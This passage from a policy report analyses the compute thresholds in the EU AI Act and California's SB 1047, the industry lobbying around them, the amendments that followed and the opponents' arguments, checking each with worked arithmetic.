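- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on from attack. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. In the December draft, the Commission could also impose its own common rules if no adequate code was ready in time.

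Most of these duties fit Heim and Koessler's view that compute should serve as a first filter, but the requirement to reduce risks goes further. Heim and Koessler suggest that the codes should base the precise measures on a model's evaluation results, so that a developer has less to do if its model turns out to be fairly harmless.

The December draft weakened one element of Spain's October plan. Spain had wanted vetted outsiders to test the most capable models, along with independent audits. The draft required adversarial testing but let developers choose internal testers, external testers or both. Google had campaigned against compulsory outside testing, while Aleph Alpha had publicly accepted it for closed models, so the draft was closer to Google's position.

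### Whose models were above the threshold

Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in early 2024 that GPT-4 was the only AI system in the world above 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler gave a longer list in July 2024. Inflection-2 was the only model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported exceeding the threshold. Outside estimates also put GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above it, and there might have been a handful more. Companies rarely published their training compute, so outsiders could not be certain how many models were above the threshold in December 2023. But the number was small, and all the models named came from American companies.

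Mistral and Aleph Alpha were below the threshold. In Mistral's case, the formula from the start of this report shows by how much. Mistral 7B, the model that Google had mentioned in its lobbying paper, has about 7 billion parameters. To reach 10^25 FLOP with a model of that size, a developer would need to train it on

D ≈ 10^25 ÷ (6 × 7 × 10^9) ≈ 2.4 × 10^14 tokens,

or 240 trillion. That is about 15 times the amount of text that Meta later used for Llama 3.1.

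This gap may not have protected Mistral for long. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024), a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, guessed that Mistral's new model, Mistral Large, had probably exceeded the EU threshold by March. Clark reasoned that a run of 10^25 FLOP cost around $10 million and that many companies had spent more than that, so the EU would end up regulating "far more companies/AI systems" than it had expected. Clark acknowledged that this was a guess, and Heim and Koessler did not name Mistral Large among their examples four months later. But the general point about cost was sound, and Mistral was likely to outgrow the threshold it had won if its business went well.

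### The governments' vote of February 2024

The 27 governments still had to approve the December deal, and France, Germany and Italy received it coldly. France, the main opponent, tried to delay the vote and find enough allies to win concessions or even reject the text, according to Bertuzzi. Belgium, which took over the Council presidency in January, refused to reopen the main provisions because Parliament might then have withdrawn its support. Belgium presented the final text on 24 January and kept to a tight timetable, partly to limit last-minute lobbying.

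Germany changed sides in the week of the vote. Volker Wissing, the digital minister, had held out against the Act, but he was isolated within the governing coalition and had to drop his reservations. France and Italy alone represented about 28% of the EU's population, short of the 35% needed to block the text. They would also have needed at least two more countries. Italy then decided not to oppose the Act. It had no leading AI start-up to defend, and it held the presidency of the G7, where AI was an important subject that year.

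The French government was divided. The economy ministry criticised the Act, but the culture ministry wanted its protections for copyright holders and the interior ministry was content with its exceptions for the police. Mistral's arguments had most weight with officials who dealt with industrial policy, but other officials also had to agree on the French position.

The ambassadors of all 27 countries approved the Act on 2 February. France, which had failed to get the compute test removed, attached conditions, including a request that the Commission reassess the threshold and the criteria for identifying models with systemic risk. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March.

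### What the campaign won

The two founders whose companies had led the campaign were satisfied with the result. Mensch told Le Monde that "in its final form, the AI Act is perfectly manageable for us". Andrulis called the current version "fine" and credited "significant improvements on the finish line". Corporate Europe Observatory, which quotes both, sees these remarks as further evidence that the companies had captured the process. However, Mensch said the Act should not force Mistral to disclose business secrets.

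Compared with Parliament's text of June 2023, the final Act was a large concession to Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Parliament had wanted developers of all foundation models to reduce foreseeable risks, with the involvement of independent experts. Under the final Act, developers below the threshold mainly have to document their models, inform other firms and respect copyright. This removed the strongest version of the two companies' complaint about costs.

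The campaign failed to secure the demands in the November non-paper, in which the three governments had asked for self-regulation and opposed a two-tier system. The Act instead included binding duties for all general-purpose models, a second tier and a Commission office to enforce the rules. It was also stricter than the position the governments had adopted in December 2022. Kutterer explains that under that text, a developer could have avoided the requirements by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service.

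How much of the relief for smaller developers came from the autumn lobbying is also hard to tell. Spain had proposed reserving the heaviest duties for very capable models in October, before the non-paper, and the three governments had opposed the tiers that ended up sparing their own companies. The campaign more plausibly affected the duties within each tier. Between October and December, the upper tier lost compulsory audits and outside testing, and the lower tier lost the duty to evaluate models. These changes match what some of the companies wanted, but the negotiators had many other demands to satisfy, and the drafts do not show whose argument persuaded them.

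Supporters of binding rules were not fully satisfied either. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), the legal scholar Philipp Hacker congratulated the lawmakers "who stayed strong" during the negotiations but criticised the provisions on foundation models.

### Microsoft's deal with Mistral

In late February 2024, less than four weeks after the governments' vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would invest €15 million, and Mistral would train and distribute its models on Microsoft's servers. Mistral and its supporters had argued that strict rules would make a sovereign European AI industry impossible, so a partnership with one of the largest American technology companies embarrassed the politicians who had defended Mistral.

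The timing also raised the more serious suspicion that Microsoft had used Mistral as a front. According to the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, people involved in the negotiations had noticed that Microsoft, Google and other large American companies lobbied less towards the end, when Mistral was making similar arguments for them. Green members of the European Parliament asked commissioners Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral in this way, in breach of the rules on lobbying transparency and conflicts of interest. The Commission separately said it would look into the partnership under competition law.

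The evidence for coordination is circumstantial. Bertuzzi asked whether the two companies were already preparing their deal during the negotiations on the Act. Even if they were, Mistral had strong reasons of its own to oppose the rules, and O had been campaigning against them since June 2023. The American companies could also have lobbied less because they saw that Mistral was already lobbying, without any agreement.

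The MEPs still had good reason to ask. French ministers had defended Mistral as an independent European alternative to the American companies. If Mistral was already discussing a partnership with Microsoft at the time, the ministers might have given its arguments less weight had they known. But if Microsoft did use Mistral as a front, the threshold turned out badly for Microsoft. The 10^25 presumption covered GPT-4, which was made by Microsoft's most important AI partner, OpenAI, but not the models Mistral had on the market at the time.

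## The 10^26 threshold in SB 1047 and its amendments, February to August 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, five days after the EU governments approved the AI Act. Its sponsors were three advocacy groups: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The legislature printed twelve versions of the text, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). Wiener and an Assembly committee repeatedly rewrote the definition of a "covered model", meaning a model to which the bill would apply:

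| Printed version | New models covered | Fine-tuned versions of a covered model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | More than 10^26 operations, or comparable performance | No separate threshold |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | Separate model above 25% of the original's training compute |
| 20 June | Same, but a new regulator can change the compute figure from 2027 | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations |
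| 19 August | Same, but an existing agency has that power | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations, if the compute costs at least $10 million |

### From comparable performance to $100 million

The original bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's executive order. It also covered models that developers could expect to perform about as well as those models on common benchmarks.

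The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a 2 April hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), gives Wiener's reasons for the number. The largest models so far had been trained with about 10^25 operations. Safety tests had not found hazardous capabilities in them, but had found warning signs that much larger models might have some. Wiener therefore thought it prudent to test models above 10^26 before release. His argument was that nobody had experience with models of that size, not that danger begins at that number.

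The comparable-performance test was meant to account for better algorithms. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every year, a developer in 2027 could match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations using only 1.25 × 10^25, and the original bill would still have covered the new model.

A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice. It also argued that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year and miss small but malicious models. The committee shared the concern about clarity and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. Wiener promised to clarify the definition.

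Wiener eventually removed the performance test. The 5 June version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that compute would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The change was a response to complaints on behalf of smaller companies. A letter of 20 May from the bill's supporters, published by SafeSecureAI (2024), had acknowledged "good faith concerns" about burdens on small developers. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reported that AI start-ups were stepping up their campaign against the bill. Transformer's *Wiener* quotes him as saying, "We're not looking to cover startups." None of these sources shows who suggested the $100 million figure.

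The new condition did not exempt any existing model, because nobody was known to have trained one above 10^26. It exempted future developers that could reach 10^26 cheaply, while the loss of the performance test exempted those that could match such a model with less compute. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, supported the bill and considered this a serious retreat. He pointed out that the original threshold would have become stricter over time, whereas the new one would become looser as compute got cheaper. With F as the compute figure in the law and p as the market price of one operation, a model had to exceed

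T = max(F, $100 million ÷ p)

The earlier estimate from Meta's training data put the price of 10^26 operations at $139 million. At that price, $100 million buys only 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so the compute condition sets the threshold at 10^26. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost condition sets the threshold. If that price halved over two years, the threshold would rise to 2.9 × 10^26. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) was therefore right to describe the two conditions as roughly equivalent in July 2024, but they would not have stayed equivalent for long.

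Mowshowitz didn't expect the change to matter much, because the leading developers would soon spend far more than $100 million per model. A company spending less would usually be reproducing capabilities that a larger developer had already tested. That is some reassurance about unknown dangers, but less about misuse, since the smaller company might release an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

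### The test for fine-tuned models

The February bill treated every modified copy of a model as a "derivative" and left most duties with the original developer, however much another company had changed the copy. Under the 5 June version, a copy that another company fine-tuned with more than 25% of the original training compute counted as a separate model. Mowshowitz had suggested a similar rule and called the change "The Big Fix".

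Two weeks later an Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations, at which responsibility would pass to the company doing the fine-tuning. For an original model of 10^26 operations, the old limit would have been similar, at 2.5 × 10^25. But for a model of 10^27 operations, it would have been 2.5 × 10^26, more than eight times the new one. The fixed limit would therefore relieve developers of very large models of responsibility after much less fine-tuning.

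The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted whether any figure this high made sense. Its analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), cites a leak that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI says its models' behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens. Another company could thus change a model's behaviour with a tiny fraction of the original compute, and the original developer would still be responsible for the result. The committee wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee safety under these conditions.

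In August Wiener added a minimum cost of $10 million. Nathan Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, presents this in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as protection for people who build on open models. In July the AI company Anthropic had asked for a minimum of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. The final definition, as summarised in Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024), includes the $10 million but not the 10%.

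At 2024 prices, the new $10 million condition exempted nobody, because 3 × 10^25 operations already cost between $21 million and $42 million. But Calvin stressed that no agency could change the $10 million figure, so small companies would be safe even if a regulator later lowered the compute threshold.

### The power to change the compute figures

The same Assembly committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, also made the compute figures adjustable. Under its amendments, the Frontier Model Division, a new regulator already provided for in the bill, would update both figures by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The committee wanted the threshold to be adjustable in either direction. It would be too high if models trained with 10^25 operations became able to cause a catastrophe, and too low if models trained with 10^26 turned out to be harmless, because testing them would waste the regulator's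 time.

Anthropic wanted the state to be able to raise the main threshold, so that the law would cover fewer models as knowledge improved. In August Wiener amended the bill to let an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, revise the figures.

Neither body could change the $100 million cost condition, which the committee deliberately reserved for the legislature, so the power to lower the compute threshold was much weaker than it looked. If 10^26 operations cost $139 million, the agency could have lowered the effective threshold to 7.2 × 10^25 at most. If they cost $70 million, it could not have lowered the threshold at all, because the cost condition would already have been stricter. The agency could always have raised the threshold, so in practice the power favoured developers.

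### Two test cases

Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, at an estimated cost of $53 million. It met neither condition in the August text, so the bill would have imposed no duties on Meta for the model. A company that fine-tuned the model would also have had none, because the fine-tuning test applied only to versions of covered models.

The answer is less certain under the February definition, because somebody would have had to judge whether Llama performed about as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations when no model of that size was known. This supports the complaint that the performance test was unclear.

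A successor to Llama with three times the compute would have passed 10^26. The price of compute would then have determined whether the bill covered it. Training it would have cost about $160 million at Meta's chip performance and $2 an hour, but $80 million on Heim and Koessler's assumptions.

The February version would have covered a hypothetical model trained for $90 million with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the bill's compute threshold. From 5 June onwards, the model would have been exempt because it cost too little to train. It would have stayed exempt even if the agency had cut the compute threshold to 10^25 in 2027.

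SB 1047 would have measured its $100 million cost threshold by the average market price of cloud compute at the start of training, not by what the developer actually paid. A company that got a discount, or trained on its own chips, might have spent $90 million on compute with a market value of $110 million, and the bill would have covered its model. Developers would have made this assessment themselves and only had to be reasonable about it, so a company close to $100 million would have had some room to choose a favourable estimate.

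### The duties above the threshold

The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that a model commits autonomously; and other harms of similar severity. Developers of covered models would have had to:

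- write and follow a safety and security protocol, with tests for dangerous capabilities and safeguards against them;
- protect the model from theft and misuse, and be able to shut down its training and all copies under their control;
- refrain from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- submit to audits by outsiders;
- report safety incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours;
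- let employees report violations to the authorities, and not retaliate against them.

Companies running large computing clusters would also have had to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model.

The Assembly committee made the audits compulsory in June. It also abolished an exemption for developers who could give reasonable assurance before training that their model would not be dangerous. The Chamber of Commerce had called this exemption a "catch-22", because a developer would need to train a model to test it. Abolishing the exemption removed the contradiction, but it meant that the full set of duties applied to every covered model.

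A developer that broke the law would have faced a civil penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum for a first violation would have been $10 million.

These duties went well beyond the reporting that Biden's order required above the same threshold, and were closer to the EU's duties for models with systemic risk.

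### The August amendments

Wiener made his largest concessions on 15 August, as the bill left the Assembly Appropriations Committee. He dropped the Frontier Model Division in response to worries about what Calvin calls "excessive institutional overhead". The Government Operations Agency took over the division's three main tasks: revising the compute figures, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. Wiener kept a supervisory board and expanded it from five members to nine.

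The amendments also limited the attorney general's power to sue before anyone was hurt. Under the earlier text, the state could seek penalties from a developer with an inadequate protocol even if its model had done no damage. The amended bill allowed penalties against developers only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could still ask a court for an order to prevent harm. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) gives the example of a court requiring a developer to fix an egregious vulnerability. A developer that had barely tested a dangerous model might therefore have to stop selling it until it had done the testing, but would not pay a penalty for the earlier neglect.

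Wiener also changed the legal standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", which is familiar from negligence law, and removed the threat of perjury prosecution. Developers would have to publish their protocols and audit reports, with sensitive passages redacted.

### Anthropic's two letters

Many of these changes matched a "support if amended" letter of 23 July, in which Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill in its current form. Anthropic accepted the threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million as a starting point. It also called safety protocols a "reasonable burden" for companies able to train such models, but objected to the state deciding what the protocols should contain.

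Anthropic argued that AI safety was too new for fixed standards. Its own protocol had taken months to draft, and its first application to a product still revealed many ambiguities. It therefore wanted companies to write their own protocols and to share liability if a catastrophe resulted from a poor one. But a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets, so the threat of liability is least effective against the largest disasters. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome because it already had such a protocol.

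| Anthropic's request | August amendments |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Met, but an existing agency took over some powers |
| Restrict enforcement before harm | Partly met: fewer penalties, but court orders still possible |
| Consider the quality of the protocol when judging reasonable care | Met |
| Remove mentions of criminal penalties and perjury | Met |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing | Met |
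| Set a $10 million or 10% test for fine-tuning | Partly met: $10 million only |
| Remove customer checks by cloud companies | Not met |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents, not 72 hours | Not met |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Largely not met, apart from changes for contractors |

Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others, according to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*. Anthropic clearly influenced the amendments, but other companies and open-source developers had raised some of the same points.

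The amendments limited enforcement more than Anthropic had asked in one respect. Anthropic had wanted the state to be able to act against companies that made false statements about their protocols, whether or not anyone was harmed. According to Calvin, the August text had no civil penalty for false statements when no one was harmed, although existing law on filing false documents with public agencies could still apply.

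On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original". The company judged that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but said it was not certain. It still worried that auditors might focus on the wrong things and that the attorney general might use court orders too freely. In July it had promised support only if Wiener made all the changes it requested, and the August letter did not ask Newsom to sign.

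When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later, it said "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" SB 1047. This was much harsher than its August 2024 letter, which had praised that bill for leaving the details of the protocols to companies.

### The votes

The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes later that week by 30 to 9. Press releases from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener give slightly different figures, probably because members added or changed votes after the first count. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* gives the Assembly vote as 49 to 15, but the roll call in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists 48 members in favour. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill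 Heads to the Governor* gives the Senate vote as 29 to 9.

Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine, even though the bill was now weaker. The Senate majority was still large enough to override a veto, which takes 27 of its 40 members. The Assembly majority was six votes short of the 54 out of 80 needed for an override. The legislature sent the bill to Newsom on 9 September.

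## The case that Meta, Google, OpenAI and investors made against SB 1047

More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed SB 1047 as it moved through the legislature, over three times as many as supported it, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. The bill passed the Senate in May without major resistance, and most of the campaign against it came while the Assembly was considering it.

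### Who wrote, and what they asked for

The technology industry association Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 March, less than five weeks after Wiener introduced the bill. Todd O'Boyle, its senior director of technology policy, signed the letter. He opposed the bill outright because it put duties on frontier model developers and did nothing about people who misuse the models.

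Y Combinator, a San Francisco investor whose training programme takes about 500 start-ups a year, joined the opposition in June in a letter to the chairs of two Assembly committees, Ash Kalra and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. More than 140 founders of AI start-ups signed it, according to Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), or more than 130, according to CalMatters. The founders asked for a "balanced approach" that would burden AI no more than earlier technologies. Wiener complained on 1 July that he was still waiting for a detailed proposal.

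Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, also wrote to Wiener in June. In a five-page letter, he objected to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and to obligations on developers of open models that he considered unrealistic. This was the first time Meta had publicly opposed state AI regulation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, CalMatters reported.

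The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, sent Wiener a 14-page letter on 2 August. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, urged Wiener to reconsider the threat of perjury charges and disputed his account of the bill point by point.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a 21 August letter to Wiener from Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Kwon wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models and the states to confine themselves to subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

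On 27 August, the day before the Assembly's vote, eight groups wrote to Governor Newsom asking him to veto the bill. The trade association NetChoice (2024) published the letter, and the other signatories were the Chamber of Progress, the Bay Area Council, Context Fund, Engine, the R Street Institute, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and TechFreedom. A separate coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, or CalChamber (2024), criticised the compute threshold in the spring and asked for a veto in September.

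### How many objected to the number

Counting each of the two coalitions as one, these eight opponents raised objections in all five of the disputes over compute thresholds, but not equally often:

| Dispute | Objection | Raised by |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to regulate models | The law should target people who misuse AI | Chamber of Progress, Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz, NetChoice coalition |
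| Whether compute is the right test | Operations do not measure capability or risk | Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz, CalChamber |
| Where the number sits | A fixed figure soon becomes obsolete, or the cost condition is unclear | Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz, NetChoice coalition, CalChamber |
| Who is exempt | Start-ups or open models need more protection | Y Combinator, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
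| What duties follow | Developers would be liable for harm that is not their fault | Chamber of Progress, Y Combinator, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, NetChoice coalition, CalChamber |

Only Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz and CalChamber are on record attacking the 10^26 threshold. At least four of the eight opponents objected to regulating models, and at least six objected to liability. OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and CalChamber also argued that a state should not regulate frontier models in this way, an objection that would apply to any threshold. The lines CalMatters quotes from Google's letter are about California's business climate, not any particular provision.

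None of the eight is known to have proposed a different number. Andreessen Horowitz would probably have rejected any number, judging by an interview with Midha (2024), one of its partners, in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*. Midha called a fixed compute threshold "completely flawed" and thought the $100 million condition was no better, because both applied to models and he wanted "zero liability at the model layer".

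Meta's complaint about missing standards was a better argument than most, because it concerned a practical problem with the duties themselves. Sherman pointed out that no agreed benchmarks existed for the safety testing the bill required, and that governments and companies were still working them out. Wiener replied that the largest developers had already promised the White House and an international summit in Seoul that they would test their models. That reply shows that testing was possible, but a company risks much less with a voluntary promise than with a legal duty, where a court may later judge whether its tests were good enough.

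The NetChoice coalition also called the harms in the bill "entirely theoretical". It cited research that concluded language models pose no existential threat because they cannot acquire new skills independently. However, the bill was largely about people using a model to build weapons or attack infrastructure, which does not require the model to learn independently. The coalition was right that nobody had yet used a model to cause mass casualties, but Wiener wanted testing in order to prevent the first case.

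### Whether start-ups would have been covered

Wiener (2024) said in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups". Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) answered in August that the bill's $100 million training-cost condition was "largely meaningless", because even early-stage AI companies routinely spent more than that on training. It cited the many start-ups, including several it had backed, that had raised well over $100 million from investors.

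A start-up that raised $100 million could not spend it all on the compute for a single model, because the money also had to pay for staff, experiments and running the product. To be covered, the model would also have needed more than 10^26 operations, which nobody was known to have used. But Wiener's reply was too sweeping, since the bill had no exemption based on a company's age or size. A very well-funded start-up that trained a model above both thresholds would have had the same duties as Google.

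Andreessen Horowitz was right that a company fine-tuning a covered model could become responsible for it without spending any minimum amount. At the time, the text set only a compute threshold for fine-tuning, at 3 × 10^25 operations. Wiener added the $10 million minimum two weeks later. But the firm also mistakenly wrote that at least three existing models exceeded this compute threshold, naming Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and, by estimates, GPT-4. The threshold applied only to operations used to fine-tune a model that the bill already covered, but the firm counted the operations used to train these three from scratch. None was known to have reached 10^26 operations, so the bill would have covered none of them.

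The firm's broadest claim was that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way". In fact, the original developer would have remained responsible until another company's fine-tuning reached the compute threshold. A start-up adapting a covered model for legal research, for example, would have used a tiny fraction of that compute.

SB 1047 could still have affected start-ups it did not cover. Andreessen Horowitz warned that these companies might lose access to a model if the attorney general had it shut down, and Meta warned that developers might stop releasing open models. These concerns were more reasonable than the claim that start-ups would have to comply themselves, and the sponsors' assurances about the $100 million threshold did not address them.

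### Whether falling costs would have brought in ordinary firms

In a June interview, Midha argued that better algorithms would soon let developers match a model trained with 10^26 operations using far fewer, and concluded that the threshold would "quickly expand" to cover many more models. That conclusion does not follow, because a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations falls below a fixed threshold, however capable it is. His argument would have been sound against the February bill, which also covered models with comparable performance, but Wiener had removed that test two weeks before the interview appeared.

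Cheaper computing would have let more companies reach 10^26, but the $100 million condition would have exempted those that did so for less.

Andreessen Horowitz's August letter made a different argument, that the compute used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold each year. At that rate, a developer that had used 3.8 × 10^25 operations for one model, as Meta had for Llama, would use about 1.6 × 10^26 a year later. The bill would therefore soon have covered some new models. But most of the growth would have come from higher spending. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years, it buys about 1.4 times as much each year, so spending would have to rise by

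4.1 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 2.9 times a year.

If the earlier estimate that Llama cost $53 million to train is right, its successor would cost about $155 million, which few ordinary firms could afford.

The firm also compared the threshold to American export controls of the 1990s, which restricted sales of supercomputers less powerful than today's smartphones. Its interviewer went further and told Midha that an Apple Macintosh G4 had enough computing power to count as a national security threat under "this bill's parameters". This confuses the speed of a computer with the total number of operations used to train a model. Andreessen Horowitz puts the speed of an iPhone 14 at 15.8 trillion operations per second. At that speed, reaching 10^26 would take

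10^26 ÷ (1.58 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^12 seconds,

or about 200,000 years. The history of export controls is still a fair warning that technical thresholds become outdated, and Wiener's answer was that the regulator could change the compute figure from 2027. Andreessen Horowitz objected that this gave the regulator too much discretion over start-ups. But the regulator could not have lowered the $100 million condition.

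Critics also found the cost condition hard to apply. Midha asked whether it included salaries, data and earlier training runs. The bill counted the price of the computation but not salaries or data, which settled part of his question. The NetChoice coalition made the stronger point that the bill's "average market price" would be hard to establish, because cloud companies negotiate prices and discounts with individual customers. The earlier estimates of $70 million and $139 million for 10^26 operations fall on opposite sides of the cost threshold. This uncertainty would have mattered to a developer planning a run of about that size, but not to a company spending $5 million.

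### Whether developers risked jail

In Y Combinator's letter, the founders wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. The claim was based on a clause that required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.

Wiener called this "categorically false" and explained that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath. A developer that honestly reported its tests but turned out to be wrong would not have committed it. Andreessen Horowitz conceded a month later that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* nevertheless likened the clause to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang, although the crime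 would have been lying to the state, not making a tool that somebody else misused.

Ramaswamy explained a real drawback of the perjury clause more carefully. Company officers would have had to swear to predictions, such as how likely their safeguards were to fail. Their lawyers would have advised them to list every conceivable risk, and the state would have learned little from the long lists. Wiener removed the clause in August, before the legislature's final votes.

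Opponents also exaggerated the duty of care. Midha told listeners that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for the harms in the bill. *Lies and deception*, Lovely's polemic in favour of the bill, points out that the bill required only "reasonable assurance" and expressly did not demand certainty. Andreessen Horowitz quoted that definition in its August letter and complained that the phrase was vague. By September the standard was "reasonable care", but CalChamber still told Newsom that the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees".

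Wiener also overstated his case on civil liability. He wrote in July that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The bill then also let the state seek penalties when no harm had occurred, a power that Wiener limited in August. Andreessen Horowitz was therefore right that the bill created new liability.

Wiener also replied that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer under existing law. Ramaswamy answered that contracts between software companies and their users usually limit such claims. That is true for customers who lose money, but it matters much less for the harms the bill covers, because most victims of a biological attack would have no contract with the developer.

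### Whether companies would leave California

Y Combinator's founders argued that developers would leave California because companies elsewhere would be "free from this burden." Wiener replied that the bill applied to all developers doing business in the state, wherever they were headquartered, so moving to Texas would not exempt them.

The text was less clear than he suggested. Ramaswamy noted that it did not limit the law to developers that did business in California or with Californians. Courts presume that a state's laws do not reach beyond its borders, so a judge might have applied the bill only to work done in California. But Ramaswamy also argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it heavily burdened interstate commerce. That argument depends on the bill affecting companies elsewhere, whereas the argument about relocation depends on a company being able to escape the bill by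 leaving. A lawyer may present both as alternatives, but a legislator could not sensibly give both full weight.

Andreessen Horowitz offered some evidence that companies were already leaving California: it had ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs, and Tesla had moved its headquarters to Texas. These events predate SB 1047 and do not show how many companies would leave because they had to test their largest models.

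People in the industry had predicted an exodus when California passed its privacy law in 2018, and it did not happen, which supports Wiener's position. The comparison is imperfect because the privacy law did not make companies responsible for catastrophes. If Wiener was right that the bill covered any company selling in California, wherever it was based, a company that kept selling there would have gained little by moving.

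Opponents had better evidence that companies might stay but withhold products. Andreessen Horowitz and Lofgren (2024), a Democratic congresswoman from California, both cited Meta's decision not to release an advanced Llama model in the EU. Andreessen Horowitz also mentioned Apple's delay of AI features in Europe, but according to the article it cited, the delay was due to the EU's competition law for large platforms, not its AI rules.

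### Whether Washington should have acted instead

In OpenAI's letter, Kwon argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks are matters of national security, on which federal agencies have far more expertise than a state attorney general, and that different rules in each state would slow the industry down. He hardly discussed the bill's duties and did not mention the 10^26 threshold, the $100 million condition or the audits. Trade associations had made arguments similar to Kwon's since the spring. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) urged legislators to support a national approach and noted that many of its members had signed the White House's voluntary commitments.

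The argument about expertise is strong, because a state agency has no experience assessing whether a model could help somebody build a nuclear weapon, and the relevant information is often secret. If Congress had been about to impose similar duties, California would have had little reason to go first.

But Congress had mostly given up on AI legislation until after the November elections, according to *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024). Kwon listed three federal bills that OpenAI supported. He said one would formally back the federal AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to research computing, and the third would pay for AI education. As he described them, none would have required a developer to test a model before release. The other federal measures he relied on were Biden's executive order and the voluntary commitments. The Republican Party had already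 promised to repeal the order, and Trump did so five months later.

Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, told Lofgren that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks", so California had legislated on privacy and net neutrality on its own. He also recalled that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had once recommended that the federal government license AI developers, a much heavier burden than SB 1047. Altman's earlier position fits OpenAI's preference for federal rules, but it weakens the argument that the duties themselves were excessive.

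### How the opponents campaigned

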